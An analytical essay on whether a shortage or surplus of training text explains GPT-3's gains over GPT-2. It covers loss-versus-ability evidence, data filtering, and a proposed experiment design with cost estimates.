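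Some studies do not find that the best filter loosens as compute grows. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend after accounting for noise in the scores. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares repeated training on small, strictly filtered corpora with training on larger, more loosely filtered ones, and Mohri and colleagues cite it as evidence that repeating the better text can work better when compute is limited. The DCLM-Baseline team found that corpora ranked much the same for models from 400 million to 7 billion parameters. These findings and the case for unfiltered text can all be true, because that case depends on training runs long enough to exhaust the filtered text, and the DCLM-Baseline team kept to about 20 tokens per parameter.

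OpenAI discarded most of the crawled pages but still had more filtered text than it used to train GPT-3. Training used 300 billion tokens from all sources and covered less than half of the filtered crawl. The raw crawl held about 32 trillion tokens, assuming it had the same number of tokens per byte as the part OpenAI kept.

A GPT-3 trained only on WebText would have had 17.5 parameters for each unique token, much closer to the situation in these experiments. In the 670-million-token experiment, RefinedWeb's rules left about 87 million tokens, so the billion-parameter model had 11.5 parameters for each. One pass through the raw text beat any number of passes through the clean text. GPT-3's actual corpus was also far cleaner than a raw crawl, so even if its average page was somewhat worse than WebText's, the larger amount of text would very likely have made up for it.

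The same reasoning supports OpenAI's choice to train GPT-2 on WebText, a small, clean corpus. RefinedWeb's rules would reduce a raw crawl of about 77 billion tokens to WebText's size. If the raw text became the better choice after ten passes, which is probably too few for a collection that large, a model of about GPT-2's size would have to process 770 billion tokens to reach that point. GPT-2 probably processed about 131 billion.

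### The corpora of GPT-2 and GPT-3

About four fifths of GPT-3's training text came from an enlarged WebText or from pages that a classifier had picked partly because they resembled WebText. Radford and colleagues had relied on Reddit users to choose WebText's pages, and a classifier that imitates those users' choices is unlikely to choose better. The main change from GPT-2 in this part of the corpus was therefore the amount of text.

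The remaining fifth, books and Wikipedia, mostly added new kinds of text. WebText had no Wikipedia pages, and training on more pages about other things can't make up for missing subjects. The added text probably helped on tests such as LAMBADA and factual questions, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much because the company never released the corpus.

The filter also makes it harder to separate the effect of more text from the effect of better text, because it improved quality control and gave OpenAI hundreds of billions of usable tokens. GPT-3's corpus was much larger than WebText and higher in quality than the raw crawl.

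The twelvefold gain in the 2026 grid doesn't apply to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It includes six years of work on filters, including classifiers trained to find pages that improve models, and it was measured on models too small to run short of text. In the same grid, the Pile, which was released only months after GPT-3, did worse than the copy of GPT-2's corpus. The 2025 essay's case applies even less, because it concerns text that experts or other models wrote to teach particular skills, while GPT-3 was trained on ordinary web pages, books and encyclopedia articles.

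## Would the split differ for abilities rather than loss?

Most of the shares calculated so far are shares of the fall in loss. But GPT-2 and GPT-3 impressed people with their abilities, such as answering questions or picking up a new task from a few examples, and text's share of those gains can be quite different. In the worked example below, text accounts for 62 percent of the fall in loss. On a task that models can do only below a certain loss, text's share of the gain is 0 percent if we add the text first and 100 percent if we add it last.

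The split for loss applies to abilities only if models with equal loss have equal abilities, however they reached that loss. Suppose two models both have a loss of 2.2 nats, one because it is large and the other because it trained on more text. If their test scores are equal, we can predict the scores from the loss alone. If the large model scores higher, its size improved its abilities in a way that the loss does not measure, and the split for loss gives text too much credit.

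### Evidence that equal loss means equal ability

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. They tested the models about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. The scores for all three sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss but, on most tests, not when plotted against compute.

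They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Models that reached the same loss with different combinations of size and amount of text again scored about the same.

Kaplan and colleagues had found something similar for loss on other kinds of text. They trained models only on WebText2, then measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. As loss on WebText2 fell, loss on the other collections fell too, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. If a small model at the end of its training and a large one partway through had the same loss on WebText2, they had about the same loss on the other collections. This suggests that the improvement was not limited to the kind of pages in WebText2, which Reddit users had linked to, but it is evidence about loss, not test scores.

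In all these comparisons the training corpus stayed the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence". Citing earlier work, they say it holds across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the training data do not change. OpenAI changed the data between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the correspondence is better evidence about the eight sizes of GPT-3, which all trained on the same mixture, than about the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

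Changing the training text can greatly affect a model's abilities. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on web pages, code and mathematics with models trained on C4, which contains only web pages. The C4 models kept improving at general questions as they grew, but scored no better than chance on code and mathematics.

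Du and colleagues' runs also repeated little text, since 93 percent of the documents in their corpus appeared only once in training. We therefore can't use them to determine whether a GPT-3 that had gone through WebText 30 times would have had the abilities expected from its loss.

### Evidence against

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that models with the same loss can have different abilities. They trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text, which they generated from known rules or with another language model. This let them calculate the lowest possible loss. Once the models' loss was close to that minimum, the researchers tested how much useful information a simple classifier could extract from each model's internal representation of a sentence.

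Larger models did better even when their loss was almost the same. The gains from size were 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percent on the three kinds of artificial text. Liu and colleagues also trained a model with 235 million parameters in a way designed to worsen its performance on later tasks. Its loss was 3.206 nats, against 3.204 for a normally trained model of the same size, but its accuracy on one task was 42.3 percent instead of 49.2 percent.

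This shows that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability, but the conditions were unusual. Du and colleagues object that large language models are far from their lowest possible loss, and that Liu and colleagues trained a classifier or the model itself on each task instead of prompting the model. Both objections seem fair, and Liu and colleagues say the effect is most prominent near the minimum loss.

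*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) provides some evidence from ordinary text too. It compares models of the same family, size and training length that differ only in weight decay, the setting that discourages memorising. Some had similar losses but different results on later tasks, and in a few groups a model with a lower loss did worse. Strong weight decay is one of the methods that would have made the most of a small collection like WebText, so the loss of a GPT-3 trained that way on WebText alone might be a poor guide to its abilities.

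### How a threshold changes the shares

Even if equal loss always means equal ability, the shares for ability match those for loss only if scores rise in a straight line as loss falls. Du and colleagues found that on four of their harder tests, including MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats. After that, scores rose steadily. The threshold remained when they scored MMLU by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so it was not just a result of marking answers right or wrong.

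We can see what a threshold does by using the Chinchilla law with its published constants, and counting each page of WebText once. Text then accounts for 62 percent of the fall in loss in either order:

| | 10 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.65 | 2.25 |
| 175 billion parameters | 2.40 | 2.00 |

Suppose that a model scores zero on a task until its loss falls to 2.2 nats, and that its score then rises in proportion to any further fall. More text alone lowers the loss to 2.25, and more parameters alone lower it to 2.40, so only the model with both scores above zero. We would therefore credit text with none of the gain if we added it before the parameters, and with all of it if we added it after them.

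| Score starts to rise at a loss of | Text's share if added first | Text's share if added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 or higher | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 2.3 | 17% | 100% | 58% |
| 2.2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

So a task can have a strong interaction between text and parameters even when the loss has none. The threshold of 2.2 is only an illustration, because Du and colleagues used a different corpus and tokenizer, and their losses are not comparable with GPT-3's. The result also depends on how we count WebText. If GPT-2 saw 131 billion tokens and we treat every repeat as new text, more parameters alone bring the loss down to 2.07, below the threshold. Text's share is then 0 percent if text is added first and 33 percent if it is added last.

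The relation need not have a sharp threshold for this to happen. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that several apparently sudden abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve. Krajewski and colleagues skip the loss altogether and predict the share of correct answers, Q, from parameters and tokens:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

(For multiple-choice tests, they first adjust Q for guessing.) They fitted this law to models with up to 17 billion parameters, and its predictions for held-out runs were off by 6.4 percent on average. The two terms add up on a logarithmic scale, so a given increase in text multiplies the score by the same factor at any model size. Suppose that more text doubles a score and more parameters triple it, taking it from 10 to 60 percent. Text then adds 10 of the 50 points if it is increased first and 30 if it is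 increased last.

In Du and colleagues' runs, scores on HellaSwag and Winogrande instead rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell. A threshold therefore probably doesn't explain why GPT-3 XL accounts for only a small share of the gain on those two tests.

On many tasks, scores don't follow a simple curve as models scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed published results and found that, after a suitable transformation, task scores closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, describe some tasks where scores stop improving with scale and others where they get worse. No single formula could convert each factor's share of the improvement in loss into its share of the change in ability for all of these tasks.

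### Do facts need parameters and code need text?

The split may also depend on the skill. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget, they varied the balance between model size and training tokens to find the one that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to a test. They used 19 datasets, some with factual questions and others with programming tasks. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, they formed their hypotheses on half of the tests and checked them on the other half.

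With compute held fixed, the best model for each set of factual questions was larger, and trained on fewer tokens, than the model with the lowest loss on general validation text. The best model for each programming test was smaller and trained on more tokens.

Part of the difference came from the training mixture, which was 58 percent factual documents and 20 percent code. Roberts and colleagues varied these proportions at the smallest compute budget and found that increasing the share of text relevant to a skill increased the best model size for that skill. But with equal proportions, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for code. The two sizes matched only when the mixture had about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

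Roberts and colleagues chart the gap between the skills but do not give a single figure for it. They give figures for validation texts, which are a rough guide because loss on web pages behaved like loss on factual questions, and loss on a code collection behaved like loss on programming tests. The best model size differed between these texts by over 30 percent at the smallest compute budget and by over 10 percent at the three largest.

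This difference would change the split only modestly. With the exponents of the refitted Chinchilla law, a 30 percent larger best model size means that extra parameters are worth about 20 percent more relative to extra text. A text share of 57 percent, for example, would fall to about 52 percent. The choice of skill therefore affects the split much less than the order in which we add the inputs, at least for skills that the corpus covers.

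Later work on factual recall supports the idea that models need more parameters to store more facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests 31 models and reports that recall in the Pythia family, whose models all trained on the same collection of text, rose from 13 percent at 160 million parameters to 53 percent at 12 billion. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that the amount a model can memorise grows in proportion to its number of parameters. A model has to store each unrelated fact separately, whereas it can learn a rule of grammar once and use it everywhere.

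A model's factual knowledge also depends on what its training text contains. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) predicts recall from model size and from how common a topic is, and cites an earlier estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, GPT-3 could store 350 billion bits. WebText has 10 billion tokens, and a model like GPT-2, with a loss of 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) per token, leaves about 33 billion bits of it unpredicted. GPT-3 had room in principle for about ten times that much, though most of those bits concern wording rather than facts, and a model would need many passes to store them all. On factual questions, a GPT-3 trained only on WebText would probably have been limited by the facts in that text long before it reached its storage capacity.

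### Few-shot learning in GPT-3

Few-shot learning means doing a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training. The larger GPT-3 models were much better at it, especially at two-digit addition, which suggests but does not prove that the ability came from model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) even defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack.

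But the larger models may still have needed the 300 billion tokens that the whole family trained on. In the example above, with only 10 billion tokens and no benefit from repetition, the loss never falls below 2.34 nats, so no model would reach the 2.2-nat threshold and acquire the ability, however large. With 300 billion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 2.5 billion parameters. Someone comparing the GPT-3 models would see the ability appear between 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and would naturally credit the extra parameters.

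If few-shot learning depends only on loss, more text and more parameters are alternative ways to improve it. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) supports this for Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, as GPT-3's do. Perplexity strongly predicted how well the models learned from examples on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of their size. But these models were all trained on the same corpus. Du and colleagues cite work by Shin and others in which low perplexity did not always mean good few-shot learning when the corpus changed, and Liu and colleagues cite work by Xie and others in which larger models were better at few-shot learning despite similar perplexity. Shin's result would mean that the choice of text contributed more to GPT-3's few-shot learning than a split based on loss suggests, and Xie's would mean the same for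 parameters.

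## What would a clean test of a data overhang require?

A clean test would need at least one transformer trained with GPT-3's compute on no more text than WebText held, and nobody has published such a model. At 2026 prices, the compute for that run would cost about $600,000, or perhaps twice that in practice. The experimenters would also have to decide beforehand what result would count against the hypothesis.

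### A version that can fail

To say that a data overhang lay behind GPT-3 is to make three claims, any of which could be false:

- Enough usable text existed several years before 2020.
- With the compute of those years, that text would have improved language models only slightly.
- With GPT-3's compute, a model that had only a WebText-sized collection would have lost most of the improvement over GPT-2.

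The test needs numbers for "slightly" and "most." For example, it could count a result as an overhang only if adding the extra text at the earlier compute produces less than a quarter of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and withholding that text at GPT-3's compute removes more than half of the gain. These thresholds are arbitrary, but unless researchers set them before training starts, almost any result could be called an overhang.

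The text very probably existed, since Buck and colleagues had already built models from nearly a trillion tokens of Common Crawl by 2014. It is unclear how many of those tokens were usable. About a quarter would have had to pass filtering to match the amount of unique text GPT-3 was trained on, and OpenAI's filter later discarded nearly all of the raw crawl.

The claim about earlier compute follows almost entirely from arithmetic. A large language model of about 2015 used roughly 10¹⁹ operations, the largest budget in the 2026 grid. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would end before one full pass through WebText, so more text of the same kind can't help it. At the same ratio, a run with GPT-2's estimated compute would go through WebText about six times, and one with GPT-3's about a hundred times.

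We can put these cases into the repeated-text formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, choosing the best model size for each. Having 10 billion unique tokens instead of 300 billion then makes no difference to the loss at the 2015 level, but raises it by 0.04 nats at GPT-2's level and by a little over 0.2 nats at GPT-3's. By this formula, about two thirds of the gain from GPT-2's level to GPT-3's would disappear without the extra text, so the hypothesis would pass the test. But no one has checked the formula anywhere near the GPT-3 case, which is why the experiment is needed.

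### Was the reserve something other than text?

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), a forum post written soon after GPT-3 appeared, Andy Jones argued that the unused reserve was money and the hardware it could buy. Jones put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so any of them could have paid for a model 100 times larger. Jones considered text as a possible limit and dismissed it. A model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books alone hold more words than that.

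Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects within months, but it did not. Nine months later, Jones still thought the budgets existed but had found it much harder than expected to persuade the people who controlled them. In a comment on the original post, the writer Gwern had argued that Google and DeepMind had the money but did not believe that simply making models larger would work.

A money overhang and a data overhang can exist together, and Jones's argument for a money overhang depends on text being plentiful. They would conflict only if compute explained the jump more or less by itself, in which case GPT-3 would have done nearly as well if trained on WebText.

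The other candidate is method. The blogger dynomight calculated that BlueGene/L, the fastest computer in the world in 2005, could have trained GPT-2 in about 41 days. At the same theoretical speed, GPT-3 would have taken about 36 years. But nobody had yet invented the transformer or several of the techniques used to train it. Dynomight thinks this was because nobody knew how good a large language model would be, so there was no reason to spend money finding out. A reader replied that it wasn't obvious there had been enough text in 2005 either.

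In a passage on Simon Willison's blog, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly recalls that progress around 2011 seemed limited mainly by algorithms. He says he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger.

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that each major advance came from a new source of data, and that if nobody had discovered transformers, LSTMs or some other design might have learned from the web instead. As evidence, it describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it matched a BERT-style transformer trained on the same data. This is only one match, for one kind of model, and it took a great deal of work. In the small-scale experiments described earlier, an LSTM fell further behind the transformer as compute increased, which suggests that not every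 design would match the transformer.

Each explanation, in its strong form, predicts something different:

| Change | Data overhang | Unused money and hardware | Missing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a large crawl at GPT-2's compute | Small gain | Small gain | Small gain |
| Use GPT-3's compute but only 10 billion unique tokens | Most of the gain over GPT-2 disappears | Most of it remains | Most of it remains, with a transformer |
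| Use GPT-3's compute and a large crawl, but train an LSTM | Most of the gain remains | Most of it remains | Most of it disappears |
| Replace a 2019 crawl with one from before 2015 | Little change | No prediction | No prediction |

The results could easily be mixed. If withholding the text and withholding the transformer each removed 70 percent of the gain, then both were necessary and neither is the sole explanation.

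### Eighteen combinations

The full experiment trains models with every combination of three text supplies, three amounts of compute and two recipes. The supplies are 1 billion tokens, to represent the collections people used before they trained on the web at scale; 10 billion, to represent WebText; and at least 300 billion from web pages crawled before 2015. The compute levels are 10¹⁹, 1.2 × 10²¹ and 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The recipes are an LSTM from about 2015 and GPT-3's transformer.

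A web crawler records when it fetched each page, and a page fetched in 2014 can't contain anything written later. But the filter could still let in later knowledge if someone trained it on recent examples of good writing. It should learn from examples that also existed before 2015, such as pages that Reddit users had linked to by then.

The two smaller supplies should be random samples of the large one, drawn after duplicates are removed, so that the supplies differ in size but not in average quality. The historical collections also differed in how their pages were chosen. A few extra runs at GPT-2's compute could measure that effect separately from the main result, by comparing OpenWebText, the public copy of WebText, with a random sample of the same size.

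Random samples also make it easier to find neutral test text. Pages held out from the same crawl are equally close to all three supplies, which they would not be if one supply were books and another were Reddit links. Comparing an old crawl with a recent one takes more care. *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests on how well models represent the past, found that models trained mainly on modern text could do worse than chance at choosing genuine period answers. The answers were long enough for their style to outweigh their content, and the models gave a higher probability to wrong answers that sounded modern. Using short answers and several kinds of test text from before both cutoff dates would reduce this problem.

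All the models should share one tokenizer, because a loss per token means something different when the tokens are longer.

The experimenters also need to control the number of unique tokens separately from the total number of tokens seen in training. For the main comparison, they could train two 175-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens each, one using text that never repeats and the other using a 10-billion-token sample 30 times, so that only the amount of unique text differs. In a second version, they would choose the best model size and training length for each dataset. This comparison is fairer because someone with only 10 billion tokens could choose a smaller model.

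### Tuning every combination

Tuning one side of a comparison like this and leaving the other with inherited settings can easily spoil it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a study of architectures in which researchers trained 64 models at three sizes. After they tuned the learning rate, an ordinary Llama design with 8 billion parameters scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's transformer baseline, which had the same data and budget. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, differences between architectures could almost vanish once every model was carefully tuned.

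Settings matter even more for a model that repeats its text. If the WebText-sized run kept the weight decay from the GPT-3 paper, which was far too low for Kim and colleagues' largest models, it might do badly because of that setting, and the amount of text would then look more important than it was. A run with methods from 2025 would show how much the extra text helps now, which differs from how much it helped OpenAI in 2020. It would be sensible to train the model with less text both ways and report both results.

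The old recipe should get the same treatment. Gundlach and colleagues found that one-layer LSTMs did better than two-layer ones at both the smallest and largest sizes they tried, but nobody knows what shape would be best at GPT-3's compute. They also built a "retro" transformer, which replaces the newer components with older ones. Adding such a model to the experiment would show whether any advantage came from the transformer itself or from later refinements.

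*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) is a useful small-scale example of the whole design. It compares five kinds of change to a transformer with 51 million parameters, tests them in combination, and repeats every combination selected. It cites earlier findings that the ranking of training algorithms depends on how well each is tuned and on the length of the final run, and that a fair comparison should count the compute spent on tuning. For a test of a data overhang, that means giving every combination the same tuning budget.

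Runs should be repeated where possible because, as *Physics of Language Models* warns, a single run can end on a lucky checkpoint. Three runs with different random seeds would be practical at the two lower compute levels, but at the highest, one run each would probably have to do. The expected difference there is about 0.2 nats, and the variation among the smaller runs would give some idea of whether chance could produce it.

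### What would it cost?

Karpathy has published the figures needed for an estimate (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week, which cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy's program nanochat reached a slightly higher score than GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests in 3.04 hours, on one machine with eight H100 chips, for about $73.

That is a 600-fold reduction, but most of it can't be used here. The documentation for nanochat puts a run of this kind at about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-2. So the cost fell roughly 30-fold because the new run needs less computing, and only 20-fold because computing became cheaper. A test of the overhang has to use the full amount of compute, so only the fall in price helps. (The 30 depends on GPT-2's unpublished run length. The estimates that dynomight collected range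 from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations.)

At $73 for 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, a run costs about $18 with the 2015 level of compute, $2,200 with GPT-2's, and $575,000 with GPT-3's. The last figure is probably too low, and the real cost could well be twice as high, because a model with 175 billion parameters doesn't fit on a single eight-chip machine and chips compute more slowly when they have to exchange data over a network. If the network caused no slowdown, the GPT-3-scale run would take about eight days on 128 such machines.

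| Question | Runs to compare | Computing for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Could 2015 models have used more text? | Transformers with 10¹⁹ operations, on 1 billion and 10 billion unique tokens | $37 |
| Would more text have helped GPT-2? | Transformers at GPT-2's compute, on 10 billion and 300 billion | $4,400 |
| How much of GPT-3's gain needed the text? | The same at GPT-3's compute | $1.15 million |
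| Was the transformer necessary? | LSTM and transformer at GPT-3's compute, on 300 billion | $1.15 million |
| Would older pages have been enough? | Transformers at GPT-3's compute, on crawls from before 2015 and up to 2019 | $1.15 million |

The first pair might show a real difference. A run of 10¹⁹ operations would go through 1 billion tokens nearly six times, and the penalty under the repeated-text formula is a bit under 0.1 nats. Researchers in 2015 may have been slightly short of text if they kept to the standard collections, though they did not need a whole crawl.

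The last three pairs share a run, so together they require training four large models, which would cost about $2.3 million before tuning. Training all six combinations at GPT-3's compute would cost $3.5 million with one run each and over $10 million with three. The LSTM is the least practical part because it has to read tokens one after another. It can't make full use of modern chips, so the same number of operations would take much longer and cost more.

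The two runs needed to settle the central question about text would cost about $1 million to $2.5 million. At the price per operation that Karpathy's figures imply for 2019, GPT-3's compute alone would have cost about $11 million, roughly twice what Jones assumed. Either sum was tiny compared with the budgets of the largest technology companies, which supports the view that money was available. The experiment can't test that view, because it measures only what a run achieves, not who would have paid for it.

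### What could smaller runs show?

A smaller test costing a few thousand dollars might provide much of the answer. A model with 17.5 billion parameters, trained for 30 passes on 1 billion tokens, would have as little text for its size as GPT-3 would have if trained on WebText. Because the model and the training run would both be a tenth of full size, the test would take a hundredth of the compute and cost about $5,750. At a hundredth of full size, with 1.75 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, it would cost about $57.

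The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues predicts that text's share of the gain will stay the same in these miniatures if we shrink the parameters, the unique text and the tokens seen by the same factor, because every shortage in the formula then grows by the same proportion. Under Kaplan's rule, the text a model needs grows more slowly than the model does, so a miniature would exaggerate the shortage of text. Training miniatures at several sizes would show which is closer to the truth. If text's share held steady from a hundredth of full size to a tenth, we would have to extrapolate only tenfold in size to reach GPT-3, far less than for most of the shares calculated so far.

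This test would still leave some questions unanswered. GPT-3's two-digit addition hardly worked below 13 billion parameters, so the smaller miniatures couldn't show whether that ability needed the extra text. The smallest versions of GPT-2 would also be misleading, because a model with 15 million parameters uses most of them to store its vocabulary. Small runs are also a poor guide to the effect of the recipe. Comparing an LSTM with a transformer means measuring how differently they improve with compute, which requires runs across a wide range of compute.

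### Partial tests

An undated proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, comes close to part of this design. It aims to measure how much of the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain estimated by Ho and colleagues came from better data. One experiment would keep the training recipe fixed and change only the dataset, at several scales. Another would test each combination of old and new data with old and new algorithms, then use Shapley values to divide the savings between data and algorithms. A third would use the same recipe to train models on datasets from each year between 2014 and 2026.

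The yearly series would be a good test of whether older text was good enough. But the proposal doesn't mention limiting the number of unique tokens, or making runs long enough to use up the smaller datasets. Without either, the series would test the text's quality but not its supply, as the 2026 grid of seven recipes and seven corpora did. The Shapley value would also obscure the but-for contribution, which matters most for an overhang, by averaging it with other contributions. Publishing all four results of the crossed experiment would fix this without any extra runs.

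Developers sometimes test the changes in such a design in only one order. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model that draws on the training data for YandexGPT, starts from a baseline and adds new data, then a new architecture, then new settings, keeping each change. The new data improved all 13 reported scores. Because the data came first, the comparison measures its effect with the old architecture and settings, but can't show how much it would have added after the other two changes.

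Other researchers have trained models only on text from before a given date, usually to study history or to test forecasts of events the model hasn't read about. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists several such projects. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT is a series of twelve models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, each the size of the smallest GPT-2. These series vary the date of the text, as the overhang test would, but a model that small would gain little from a larger supply of text.

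The largest model of this kind with a modern counterpart is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, slightly more unique text than GPT-3 was trained on. The compute comes to about 2 × 10²² operations, a fifteenth of GPT-3's. The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and compute on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages.

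The twin did better on average. On tests of knowledge, removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. So a few hundred billion tokens written before the first electronic computers can give a language model of this size much of its ability, which is strong evidence that the necessary text existed that early.

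The books and newspapers may not have been in usable form, because people had to scan them and software had to turn the images into text. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the output of conventional text-recognition software got only 30 percent of the performance that human transcriptions of the same texts gave for the same compute. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Text can therefore go unused because nobody has processed it well enough, even when the compute is available. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with Common Crawl before it had a good filter.

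It is also harder to exclude text written after a cutoff date from printed sources than from the web. Talkie's training data was filtered for anachronisms, but the model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably from modern introductions and wrongly dated documents. Standard tests are poorly suited to models trained on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces a model with 7.24 billion parameters, notes that a low score may reflect either weak reasoning or unfamiliarity with modern language.

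In one talkie experiment, Levine and colleagues gave a series of models examples of Python programs and asked them to write new ones. The models trained on old text improved slowly with more compute, but their correct answers were all single-line programs or small changes to the examples, and they remained far behind the models trained on the web. Over the range they tried, more compute did not make up for the lack of text about programming.

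The pair doesn't test an overhang, because neither model was short of text, but it could be adapted to do so for a little over $3,000 per run at the prices above. One model with the same 13-billion-parameter design would train for 30 passes on about 750 million tokens. This would recreate the ratios between parameters, unique text and total training text that GPT-3 would have had if trained only on WebText. A second model would train on the same total number of tokens without repeats.

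### The experiment and the history

Even the full set of eighteen combinations would not show how OpenAI chose its text and compute. The experiment limits a model to 10 billion tokens, but nobody set such a limit in 2020. OpenAI built a filter for Common Crawl because it was planning a model large enough to need one. If Common Crawl had not existed, the company might have bought books, trained a smaller model, or spent the money on something else, and the experiment can't show which.

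Good results also brought in more resources. In dynomight's account, cheaper computing allowed more experiments, and promising experiments attracted people and money, which made still larger runs possible. GPT-2's success was part of the reason anyone paid for GPT-3. Suppose a large crawl would have improved a 2015 model by only 0.05 nats. That gain would be small by any measure used here, but it might have persuaded someone to build a larger model two years sooner. A test that holds compute fixed excludes this effect by design.

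Whitfill suggests that researchers who can't assign compute at random could look for an outside event that changed it without changing the quality of anyone's methods. For text, the event might be a website suddenly closing its archive to crawlers. But very few organisations were training models of this size in 2019 and 2020, so even a well-chosen event would leave only a handful of cases to compare.
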